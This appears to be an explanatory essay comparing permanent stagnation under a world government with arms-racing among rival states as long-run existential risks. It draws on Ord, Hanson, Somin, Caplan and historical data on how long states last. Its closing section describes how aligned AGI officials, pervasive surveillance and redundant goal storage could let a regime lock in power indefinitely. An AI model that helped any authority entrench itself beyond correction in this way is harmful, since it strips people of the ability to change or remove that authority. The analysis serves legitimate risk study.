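# Permanent Stagnation and Interstate Racing as Rival Long-Run Catastrophes

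## Two ways a civilization could lose its future

Permanent stagnation and interstate racing are long-run dangers that tend to come with opposite ways of organizing the world. Under a single world authority there would be no arms races between states, but the world might stop inventing things or fall under a regime with no outside power to challenge it. A world of independent states keeps some room for experiment and escape, but its members arm against one another, sometimes go to war, and have reason to rush dangerous technology into use before their rivals do. People who agree that humanity's long-run future matters enormously still disagree about which of these worlds puts it in more danger.

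Suppose biologists discover how to make a lethal and highly contagious virus with equipment costing a few thousand dollars. A ban in most countries does little good if laboratories in the remaining few can continue, but an authority with power over every laboratory on Earth could suppress the method. Ten years later, the same authority overestimates the danger of a new way of making vaccines with similar equipment, and bans that too. Many people die as a result, but nobody can show it, because no country has used the vaccines and there are no vaccinated people to compare with everyone else. Researchers who believed in the method cannot move somewhere that permits it. In a world of separate states, people would probably have discovered the mistake when one government allowed what the others banned, but the same freedom to dissent would also have undermined the ban on the virus.

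### What counts as losing the future

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", divided such catastrophes into four classes:

- Human extinction. People die out, and nothing else on Earth goes on to build a civilization in their place.
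- Permanent stagnation. People survive, perhaps for a very long time, but never get past a level of technology far below what is possible.
- Flawed realization. Civilization reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the full range of capabilities that nature allows, but in an irredeemably flawed form.
- Subsequent ruination. Civilization reaches maturity in good condition and then wrecks its prospects for good.

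The categories are defined mostly by technology. Cruelty and injustice matter only in judging whether an outcome is "flawed", which depends on one's values. It helps to include social development as well, so that permanent stagnation means humanity survives but technological and social development never resumes.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) instead asks which features of the future get locked in. The result could be a world without people (extinction), one without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or one whose civilization survives in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia).

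Both schemes depend on what "permanent" means. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours quotes Ord's test in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Under this test, a dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe if, when it ends, humanity is more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to fulfil its potential. It need not last millions of years or be impossible to escape. If the chances of a good future are intact when the dystopia ends, Ord calls it a dark age.

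A temporary slowdown and a permanent halt are different kinds of loss, even if they look identical for a century, because delay alone forfeits little on the longest timescales. In *The precipice*, Ord estimates that each year's delay in reaching other galaxies, which are steadily receding, loses about one part in five billion of what humanity could have reached. At that rate, a thousand-year standstill loses one part in five million, not counting the harm to the people who live through it. Max_Daniel (2021) makes a similar calculation for slow growth in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*. Over 500 years, growth of 3 percent a year gives 21 doublings and growth of 2 percent gives 14, a difference of roughly a hundredfold. That is a huge loss if civilization ends after those 500 years. But if civilization lasts for billions of years, physical limits force growth to level off anyway, and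 the slower path mostly reaches the same point later.

Longtermists typically count this way, because they hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) gives 10 quadrillion (10^16) as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives, more than a million times today's population. The paper also explains why longtermists concentrate on catastrophes. The effects of most actions get harder to predict further into the future, but an existential catastrophe has a clear "lock-in" mechanism that makes its effects persist. This mechanism is clearest for extinction. It is weaker for stagnation and tyranny because people have to sustain them. A ban needs officials to enforce it in every generation, and a regime needs successors who still want to run it.

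### Stagnation, lock-in and totalitarianism

Lock-in is a state in which an institution, a regime or a set of values is so entrenched that people can hardly change it. Stable totalitarianism, as 80,000 Hours defines it, is a global totalitarian regime that lasts for an extremely long time. Lock-in, stable totalitarianism and stagnation do not always occur together, although the commonly feared scenario of a permanent world government combines all three.

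A civilization could stagnate without being cruel. A world council of decent, anxious officials might license no new technology because every proposal carries some risk, yet torture nobody, hold honest elections and let people read what they like. If voters could remove the council and restart research, the stagnation would not be locked in.

A totalitarian regime has reasons to keep inventing. The economist Bryan Caplan, as summarized by 80,000 Hours, thinks that better surveillance, behavioral engineering and longer lives for leaders could make such regimes far more durable. A ruler who wants these things has to fund research, so the regime could stay in power for centuries while its science and economy grew.

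Values can lock in without a tyrant. Suppose that a rich and peaceful civilization settles permanently on today's treatment of farm animals, and that this treatment is a grave wrong. Most inhabitants would see nothing wrong. Ord calls this a desired dystopia, as distinct from an enforced dystopia, which some people want and impose on the rest, and an undesired dystopia, which nobody wants. MacAskill (2025) worries more broadly that a world can avoid extinction and comparable disasters and still fall far short of what it could have been.

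In Bostrom's scheme, worldwide stagnation counts as permanent stagnation if it never ends. Value lock-in usually counts as flawed realization, because technology can still reach maturity while the values stay wrong. If the locked-in values forbid further technology, it counts as permanent stagnation instead. Stable totalitarianism can fall into either class, depending on whether the regime freezes technology or develops it. In Ord's list, it clearly belongs among the enforced dystopias.

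### One authority or many

Fragmentation is the division of the world among independent states with no authority above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, a technical term that does not imply chaos (Jebari and Adler, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, 2025). A unified world order is any arrangement in which one authority can impose its decisions on every state. That authority may be a world state, a federation, or a hegemon, meaning one state strong enough to get its way everywhere. Unified world order is therefore a broader term than world government, the idea of all humankind under one common political authority (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *World Government*, 2006).

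Jebari and Adler use a looser notion, a "world system of governance" that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with accepted authority and greatly eases cooperation. They include voluntary unions of sovereign states as well as a centralized world state, and hold that the two are quite similar in terms of extinction risk. That is hard to accept in the case of the homemade virus, because a member that can leave a voluntary union can also let its laboratories resume work.

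The exit option is the ability of people, ideas or capital to leave one jurisdiction for another that permits what their own forbids. Ilya Somin, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes world government partly because it would remove this option, leaving people harmed by its policies unable to "vote with their feet". Even in a world of separate states, exit requires one government to let emigrants leave and another to admit them and allow what they left home to do.

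An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being one itself. The effective altruism movement's reference entry *Existential risk factor* also defines an existential security factor, which lowers that probability. Ord was inspired by public health, where researchers ask how much illness comes from cancer, and also how much illness across all diseases would disappear if nobody smoked. War between great powers is a risk factor analogous to smoking, as is a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its safety standards because the others might. Unification is hard to classify because it could be a security factor for extinction and a risk factor for lock-in.

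### Why the dangers trade off, and why only roughly

Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would lower the risk of extinction in three ways. War between great powers would become less likely, and the security competition that drives states to develop weapons carelessly would fade. The world would also cope better with problems such as pandemics and climate change, where each country is tempted to leave the effort to others.

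The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that the gain from unification would be modest. As Jebari and Adler report his argument, the United States already contains about 4 percent of the world's population, so a government answerable to everyone would have only about twenty times as much reason as the US government to care about human survival. Jebari and Adler reply that unification works by changing the structure in which governments act, whatever their concern for humanity. The reply is a good one for war between states, because a world without rival states has no such wars even if its rulers are indifferent. It is weaker for accidents in government laboratories, because the care that officials take still matters there.

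The reduction needed depends on how risk compounds over time. A hazard rate is the probability per year or century that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate *h* per century, the chance of getting through *n* centuries is (1 − *h*)^*n*. Using Ord's figure of one in six per century as an illustration, Jebari and Adler calculate an 84 percent chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Halving the rate lowers that only to 58 percent. To protect a very long future, unification would have to bring the rate close to zero and keep it there.

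Jebari and Adler need a world system to be stable, because the old risks would return if it unraveled after a few centuries. Caplan's fear of world government is largely that its worst form could be stable, because there would be no freer country left for comparison. An order that nobody can dissolve would keep the peace, but if it became timid or tyrannical, it would stay that way. The objections that Jebari and Adler answer concern the size of the benefit, its durability, its timing and the feasibility of worldwide rule, but not what the authority might do with its power. 80,000 Hours considers both dangers and thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth having, but it is unsure how to trade this against the risk of totalitarianism. The best-known case for accepting that risk is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, roughly the idea that some future technology would devastate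 civilization unless policing and global governance first became much stronger.

A unified civilization can stagnate or progress, and so can a fragmented one. Each of these four combinations can go wrong in its own ways, which complicates the choice between unification and fragmentation.

| | Developing | Stagnant |
|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | No interstate arms races, but the authority may use new technology to entrench itself, make one mistake everywhere at once, or break up in civil war | The authority blocks research or lets it wither, and no other jurisdiction shows what the world is missing |
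| **Fragmented** | Experiment and exit survive, alongside arms races, war and results of competition that nobody wanted | States slow down together or forbid the same things, and keep the weapons they already have |

A unified world that keeps developing can still destroy itself. Its scientists can misjudge a technology, and if the central authority has approved it, it will probably be in use everywhere before anyone notices the error. Its factions can also fight for control of the central authority, which would have more power than any government in history.

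War is only one of the dangers in a fragmented and developing world. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how competition can lead the world to a future that almost no one would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. Assadi argues that a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage could in principle prevent this. A defensive advantage means that the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them, favors defense. Only this condition would let states go their own way without an agreement or a ruler.

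The fragmented and stagnant world gets the least attention, although some people fear it is already taking shape. Max_Daniel reports that the progress studies community, a loose group of writers interested in what causes scientific and economic advance, worries that science is slowing, that ideas are getting harder to find and that growth may soon be over. Max_Daniel also reports that longtermists worry more that progress will continue and people will mismanage it. The slowdown that the progress writers describe would be far from permanent stagnation, but it would have happened in a world with almost two hundred sovereign states. Rivalry offers little protection against a cause that all the rivals share, such as a real shortage of discoveries or a common hostility to some technology. Caplan's argument includes a political version of this problem. If every government were totalitarian, the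 borders would remain, but nobody would have a free country to compare with their own. A stagnant world of rival states would also still have the arsenals it had when progress stopped, with no prospect of better defenses against them.

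## Why a single world order might stop innovating

A unified world order might stagnate because it would have no rival states, even though it has no inherent reason to oppose invention and its rulers might want new medicines and cheap energy as much as anyone. If it banned a technology, no other government could decide differently. No neighbor's success would embarrass it, it would be in no danger of falling behind, and it could not replace an overgrown set of rules with a simpler one from abroad.

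### One veto for the whole world

Suppose regulators wrongly reject a useful technology half the time. If one regulator decides for everybody, there is a 50% chance that nobody ever gets the technology. If ten regulators judge independently, the chance that all of them reject it is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand, and a single approval is enough for it to be used somewhere. But having more regulators also makes it more likely that at least one will wrongly approve a dangerous technology.

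In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson observes that policy already converges worldwide in medicine, finance, aviation and several other fields, because policy-makers belong to an integrated global community and hesitate to stray far from its consensus. He gives nuclear power as a case where strong regulation drove up costs and greatly curtailed an industry's potential. That happened without a world government, so having many separate states protects innovation less than their number suggests. Unification would also remove less of that protection in fields where states already adopt similar policies.

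As with the banned vaccines, people often need evidence from other countries to see that a ban is a mistake. Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, credits competition between governments with spreading successful policies. He names Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States in the twentieth and the "Asian Tigers" more recently as innovators that got ahead. The example of the West also helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) adds that totalitarian states with free neighbors must expose their future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously behind.

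A world government could try to compare policies by letting one province permit what the others forbid. But the officials who imposed the ban would have to authorize a test of their own judgment, whereas in a world of separate states another government could permit the practice without their approval.

### Nobody can vote with their feet

Under a world government, people would have no other country to move to and could at best vote. Somin objects to this loss because he thinks emigration, which he calls "foot voting," is in some ways a better way to make political choices. One ballot almost never changes the result of an election, so most people have little reason to study the issues. But a family deciding where to live has good reason to study its options, because it gets what it chooses.

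Somin concedes that a world government might remove the barriers to migration that nation-states now enforce, letting people move more freely between provinces and choose among whatever policies the provinces still controlled. He does not count on this, because many governments tolerate or enforce barriers to internal migration. The concession matters more than he allows, since being free to leave a country is of little use to someone whom no other country will admit. A world state could increase the number of people who move while leaving them nowhere to go to escape the central government's decisions.

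### Rulers without rivals

Rent-seeking means pursuing income through political favors instead of producing something people want. For example, a maker of gas lamps might ask the government to ban electric light. In a world of rival states, a government that grants this favor eventually falls behind a neighbor with electricity in industry, tax revenue and perhaps military strength. Under a world government, one ban would apply everywhere, and no rival state would put pressure on the government to lift it. Hanson argues that as outside competition weakens, politics can focus more on internal conflicts and rent-seeking, and those in power can more easily suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

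Elections could replace some of the missing pressure, but Somin expects them to work badly at this scale because voters who barely follow their own country's policies would have to judge policies for the entire world. Distance and complexity would make these policies harder to judge. The larger number of voters would not make the problem worse, since a single ballot already has a negligible effect in any large country. Somin asks how well American voters would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese.

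A world democracy might also become a dictatorship. Somin imagines a 1 percent chance of this each year, which implies a chance of about 63 percent over a century. He gives 37 percent, which is the chance that democracy survives all hundred years (0.99^100), so his assumption supports his worry more strongly than he realized. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and he thinks the true rate could be higher in a world where most people have little experience of stable democracy.

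### Hanson's argument about rot

The core of Hanson's argument about rot is that even honest, well-meaning officials may find that their rules become too tangled to change. He observes that a biosphere slowly accumulates innovations and spreads into new niches, and that industries with many different suppliers also keep improving. But individual organisms, large software systems, legal codes, single firms and empires grow for a time and then decay.

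His clearest example of how this happens is software. A program usually starts as a set of fairly separate parts. Then customers want new features and the hardware changes, so programmers make haphazard alterations that tie the parts together. Each new tie makes the next change harder, because altering one part now breaks others, and eventually the program hardly changes at all. Programmers can "refactor" it, which means reorganizing its structure without changing what it does, but this helps only temporarily. In the end they almost always replace the system with one written from scratch.

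Hanson thinks legal systems grow complex and resistant to change in a similar way. The Roman emperor Justinian had his lawyers restructure and simplify Roman law, Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe, and European conquests carried it further. Much of this successful renewal depended on a conqueror imposing new law from outside. A world government would have to simplify its own law while still representing every group that benefited from the old rules.

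Hanson leaves open whether global governance rots. He asks, without answering, whether it is more like an open field of competition or an aging organism, which features determine this, and whether keeping such a system simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

### How well the analogies fit

The comparison with law and software applies to a world government because any government makes laws, and laws depend on one another much as the parts of a program do. But a tangled legal code slows invention only where inventors need the law to change. A world state with pension rules too complicated to follow might still innovate well if its patent law were short and stable.

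Concentrated industries innovate less for a different reason, which is that they lack pressure from competitors. Hanson cites economic research to show that innovation falls sharply when very few firms dominate an industry. Two of the works he cites concern the "inverted U", the hypothesis that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition. If that is right, near-monopoly and extreme competition are both bad for innovation, so the analogy doesn't support dividing the world into as many parts as possible. One government writing the rules for all carmakers also differs from one firm making all the cars, because thousands of firms could still compete under a world government.

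Individual firms are a weaker comparison. If companies decayed from within, old ones should die more often than young ones. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) tested this on more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. One hypothesis it considered was the "liability of senescence", the idea that aging companies accumulate rules and stagnant relationships that make them less agile. This is very close to Hanson's mechanism. The death rate was roughly the same at every age, and companies had a half-life of about a decade. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 percent. Hanson accepts that death rates do not rise with age and relies on evidence that older firms grow more slowly. But a firm may grow slowly because it has already reached most of its customers.

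Empires look more like a world government, but their histories mix internal decay with defeat by rivals. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fit the territory of fourteen empires with a single equation:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − e^(αt))

Here *x* is the empire's area as a share of its maximum, and *t* is the number of years after the peak (negative before it). The constant *r* sets the speed of early expansion, and *α* sets how fast a drag on expansion builds up. The bracket is positive before the peak, so the empire grows, and negative afterward, so it shrinks at an accelerating rate. The researchers interpret the drag as a growing burden of administration and coordination, which they call the "chronophage", or time-eater. They estimate *α* for Britain at about 7 percent a year. The Colonial Service grew at a similar pace of 5 to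 7 percent a year, from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

This is weak evidence of internal decay. The same curve fits Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan and Napoleonic France, all of which foreign armies defeated, so a good fit does not distinguish internal decay from military defeat. The drag in the equation also grows with time regardless of the empire's size or policies, so eventual decline is built into the model. The researchers also removed some abrupt losses from the data as probable quirks of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822. That loss was largely real, because Brazil declared independence in 1822, and a sudden secession is quite different from a slowly growing bureaucracy.

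Hanson later added better evidence to his post, a 2023 paper by Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues titled *The vulnerability of aging states*. The paper applied statistical methods used to study death in aging humans to premodern states. Its sample covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then leveled off, which suggests that states become more fragile with age only up to a point. Some lasted for millennia. The Washington State University piece also quotes the archaeologist Tim Kohler's view that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

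A reader of Overcoming Bias doubted that any of this history applies to a world with one civilization. Rome took territory from others and later lost it to others, but a single civilization would have no one to lose territory to. The studies of empires and states also measure area and survival, which are poor guides to invention because an empire can lose half its provinces while its engineers do excellent work.

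### Collective suicide

Hanson also argues that a world government might destroy itself even without slow decay. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, also on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, the person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. Hanson thinks governments face a similar problem. He counts a government's mood as suicidal if it leads the government to misjudge or refuse to listen to reason and so destroy itself, even unintentionally. A universal government whose mood changed every second would need about 10^20 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years. In a sufficiently decentralized world, other powers tend to take over the place and resources of one that destroys itself, but if a world government did so, no other power would be left to take over.

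This protection requires the other powers to survive. Hanson acknowledges that some powers may be large enough to destroy civilization when they fall, in which case having more of them makes things worse. Suppose each such power has a 0.1 percent chance per year of destroying everyone. Humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is then 37 percent with one such power and less than 1 percent with five independent ones.

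Several readers of Overcoming Bias thought Hanson had the danger backwards. One called international war the main cause of mass suicide and disarmament the obvious remedy. Another pointed out that most historical mass suicides happened when a community had lost a battle and chose death over capture, which requires an enemy. The same reader argued that institutions dampen moods, because a change of opinion has to last for years before it produces a majority in the US Congress. On the other side, a reader warned that a world government would disarm its members but arm the forces it relied on to enforce its rules. Somin similarly fears that a tyrannical world government with a nuclear monopoly might bomb a rebellious city as a warning, since no other nuclear power could deter it.

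The readers have the better argument if civilization is confined to one planet, because rival states with world-ending arsenals have a constant reason to keep them ready. Hanson's argument is stronger if civilization has spread so widely that no single power could destroy all of it, which may be why he worries that a world government would forbid people from settling other planets.

### Federations, markets and arms budgets

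A world state could still allow a good deal of competition within it. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson himself notes that governance often uses internal competition at smaller scales. A federation could set common rules for dangerous pathogens and let its members set their own policies on vaccines, schools and taxes.

Somin doubts that the limits on central power would hold. Central governments have gained power in the United States, Canada and Australia, and constitutional safeguards often fail in a crisis. This is good evidence that federations centralize, but much weaker evidence that they stagnate, because Somin also lists the United States among the leading innovators of the twentieth century, when its federal government expanded enormously. However, the United States had foreign rivals throughout, so its record cannot show whether competition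 among provinces alone would sustain innovation.

A contributor to Cato Unbound (2007) suggested that competition might survive at the global level too. If several international bodies did similar work, each would have a reason to perform better to attract members. But members can choose freely only if no single authority stands above them, so the idea describes an alternative to a unified order more than a way to repair one.

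Inventors would also gain from a larger market. Developing a drug costs much the same whether it sells to ten million people or eight billion, so more drugs become worth developing as the market grows. Hanson counts wider trade, common standards and the joint promotion of innovation among the benefits of global governance. An unsigned reply on Overcoming Bias argues that large nations have large internal markets but are not more efficient overall than small ones, so their governments must be substantially less efficient. This inference is weak because small countries can reach large markets through trade. But trade also weakens the case for political union, since countries can have a world market without a world government. Somin points out that the World Trade Organization and its predecessor reduced protectionism while placing only modest limits on sovereignty.

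If global governance suppressed war between states, as Hanson thinks it can, a large part of the world's military spending could also go to civilian research. The authority would still need some forces to enforce its decisions, and other groups would compete for the savings. More importantly, a stagnant world government might have no pressing reason to spend money on research, even if it had plenty.

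### A rotting order might not last

If a world government rotted, it might collapse, and the stagnation would end. In an earlier Overcoming Bias post, Hanson took both survival and collapse seriously. He thought a harmful world government could preserve itself more easily than a harmful national one because it would face no outside threats. But he also expected it to over-reach, promise more than it could deliver, and command less loyalty than nations do, because people often unite against foreigners. He thought the first attempt would probably "end badly", with many people vowing never to try again. A reader of a later Overcoming Bias post predicted revolution, because people who can neither prosper nor leave have few other options.

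*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates Old World states and offers some support for the idea that states can collapse without being conquered. About 30 percent of the simulated states collapsed from within, because the number of people seeking elite positions outgrew the number of positions. Growing rivals annexed the rest. The largest empires, which had few neighbors capable of invading them, all collapsed from within. The simulation assumes this mechanism and models farming societies, so it shows that an empire without serious rivals can fall but gives little evidence of how soon a modern world state would.

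If a stagnant world order collapsed after three centuries and left several states free to resume research, the stagnation would have been a dark age in Ord's sense, not an existential catastrophe. The collapse might still do lasting damage, because a fully integrated world would have no unaffected region to rebuild from, whereas other civilizations carried on when Rome fell.

Stagnation lasts only under a government that is bad at permitting change and good at staying in power. Hanson considers this combination in *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias. He thinks a world government using present methods probably would not last long. He worries more about one using futarchy, his own proposal, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If people gave a world futarchy the goal of lasting as long as possible while keeping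 residents happy, it might prevent rivals from emerging while cultural drift led humanity toward extinction. Hanson thinks the same method might take humanity to the stars if its long-term goal ruled out collapse. Much would therefore depend on the initial goal, which a government very good at preserving itself might not let people change.

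## How long worldwide stagnation or lock-in could last

Worldwide stagnation could be an existential catastrophe or only a dark age, depending largely on how likely it is to end in any given year. If this hazard rate stays constant, it compounds as the risk of extinction does, and the average duration of stagnation is one divided by the rate.

### What permanence requires

| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
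|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 years | 0.7% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% | almost zero |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% | almost zero |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

If a regime had a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year, fewer than one in a hundred such regimes would last a thousand years. At 0.01 percent, about nine in ten would last that long, but only about one in 22,000 would reach 100,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual chance of ending would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Calling stagnation permanent therefore means claiming that revolts, reforming rulers, natural disasters and changes of mind, taken together, would almost never end it.

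A world government could last forever even if its risk of ending started high, as long as that risk kept falling fast enough. Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of ending in its first century, 5 percent in its second, 2.5 percent in its third, and so on. It then has about an 81 percent chance of never ending. If the risk per century instead settles at any level above zero, the government will eventually end.

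Nobody knows how likely a world government would be to end in a given year, and this uncertainty makes very long durations more likely than an average rate would suggest. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is 0.5 percent a year and a 5 percent chance that it is only 0.0001 percent. Averaging the two rates gives less than a 1 percent chance that the government lasts a thousand years. The correct figure is 5.6 percent, nearly all of it from the case with the lower rate. The chance of very long lock-in therefore depends more on whether anyone could build an extremely durable regime than on how long a typical one would last.

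### Caplan's argument about succession

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past regimes. He starts with how totalitarian rule ended in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and Hitler had faced no serious opposition at home since becoming dictator. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes became milder only under their successors. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave laborers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. The Soviet leaders who removed Khrushchev silenced public discussion of the Party's past, but in 1985 the leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control.

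Caplan argues that these changes happened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because economic failure forced reform. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when reform began. To last, a totalitarian regime must therefore ensure that each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before.

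Contact with freer countries makes it difficult for a regime to keep its future leaders loyal. Senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world, and they lost faith in their system when they saw that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime can protect its future leaders from this influence by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But an isolated country cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that other states can overthrow its regime at little risk. A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no free countries for its officials to envy and no rivals to catch up with. Stagnation might even help it survive, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

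Caplan admits there are few cases to test this on, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. He may also overestimate the danger of falling behind. As he points out, Stalin developed nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the Soviet economy's overriding priority. A poor and isolated state that does the same can deter invasion, as North Korea has. If rivals can't remove such regimes, having no rivals would add less to a world government's durability.

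Leaders may also want to relax a reign of terror for reasons unrelated to foreign countries. Stalin had many senior communists killed, so his successors had a personal interest in a safer system. The heirs of a world dictator would have the same interest. A reader of Econlib added that a would-be world despot would have no external enemy to use as an excuse for seizing extraordinary powers.

Caplan thinks totalitarianism could also be stable in a divided world like the one in George Orwell's *1984*, where three totalitarian superstates fight endlessly, because each state would only need to keep up with other stagnant societies. The main threat would be secession, because each additional country might liberalize and become the envy of officials elsewhere.

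### Rulers who never change their minds

Caplan puts less weight on surveillance than 80,000 Hours suggests in its summary of his views. He thinks surveillance would help a regime find dissidents but probably wouldn't make the regime last longer, because a government can already keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees the real threat to a regime as secret skeptics within the ruling party. Brain scans might identify them, and genetic tests might keep people inclined to critical thinking out of the party. New psychiatric drugs or genetic engineering might make the whole population docile. Life extension could keep the same leader in power, so succession would rarely come up.

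These methods would have to be very reliable. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. At that rate, a regime changes rulers about 70 times in a thousand years. If each new ruler has a 5 percent chance of being a reformer, the regime has about a 3 percent chance of avoiding reformers throughout. If screening lowered the chance per ruler to 1 percent, the regime's chance of avoiding reformers would rise to about 50 percent, and at 0.1 percent per ruler it would be about 93 percent.

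Life extension might prolong dictators' rule less than Caplan expects. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first. But Stalin and Mao were unusually secure, and an equally secure ruler who did not age could stay in power much longer than the average suggests.

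Caplan's 5 percent estimate of the risk (Econlib, 2008) covers regimes that last a thousand years or more. A regime that lasted only a thousand years would be far from permanent and might be no more than a dark age in Ord's sense.

### How long states have lasted

Historical states offer evidence on whether the risk of ending rises or falls with age. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that empires became neither more nor less likely to collapse as they aged. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, the 41 empires in the sample lasted 220 years on average, which implies a collapse rate of about 0.45 percent a year. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger database, with a typical lifetime of 300 years, or a rate of about 0.33 percent a year.

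By contrast, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a state's risk of ending rises for about its first two centuries, then levels off. Their 324 states existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), so the sample covers slightly less than 4,000 years, not the 5,000 that Washington State University gives. The researchers found the same pattern among the 291 polities in a second database, Seshat.

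These findings conflict over young states, but in all of them a state's risk of ending is roughly constant after two centuries. A constant risk lets states last much longer than they would if they aged like people, whose risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years. But the risk levels off at a high rate, and it would have to fall for a state to become permanent.

Great size does not seem to help political entities last longer. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE, includes nearly 700 that reached at least 100,000 square kilometers and lasted at least 50 years. Most of these, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries.

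Nearly all these states had rivals, which a world government would not. Suppose a state has a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year, and rivals account for 70 percent of that risk, as in the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. If unification removed the risk from rivals, the remaining annual risk of 0.15 percent would give the state a 22 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about a one in three million chance of lasting ten thousand. Even these odds may be too high, because in the same simulation, small independent states with room to grow collapsed from within after around 500 years, and the states that followed them lasted only about 200.

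Scheffer and colleagues excluded recent states, partly because many still exist and partly because modern states behave differently, as Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) explains. Scheffer nonetheless told the University of Exeter that the mechanisms that destabilized past societies remain relevant. *Cliophysics* reports another pattern in some modern African states, where the risk of political change is high early on, then constant for a period, and then rises as the government loses legitimacy.

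A government that looks unchallengeable may also be fragile. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose between accepting the status quo and rebelling at some loss to themselves. In the model, the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. A little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can trigger sudden collapse once political inequality has grown large enough. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test the model, so they checked how sensitive its results were to its assumptions. They describe a way such a government could fall but don't establish how often this happens.

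The end of a state is also different from the end of stagnation or lock-in. According to Resilience, Scheffer and colleagues count a range of events as the end of a state, from the arrival of a new ruling elite to the collapse of government and a fall in population. One stagnant dynasty could therefore replace another without growth resuming. Stagnation or lock-in could also end while the state survives, as happened in China, where the communist state survived Deng's reforms but its totalitarian system did not. The University of Exeter release says that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. A world government that survived in this way might abandon its values or its ban on new technology.

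### Removing the usual causes of decay

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could allow institutions to last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They mostly discuss whether such long-lived institutions are feasible and say little about how likely they are. They assume that AI developers can make AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals (the alignment problem), and that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance.

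Under these assumptions, the usual causes of a government's fall disappear. A world government has no foreign state to invade it. AI officials do not die, so there is no succession. Human soldiers and police officers can join a coup or refuse to stop one, but properly aligned AI systems would not. They could also watch the population closely enough to stop anyone from building a rival power or escaping into space. If the government kept copies of its AI systems and records all over the world, a local disaster could not destroy it.

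The goals of the AI officials might still change. Computers can store a description of those goals reliably by keeping several copies and using the version that most copies share. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. But the officials must also learn about the world, and what they learn might change their goals even without a copying error.

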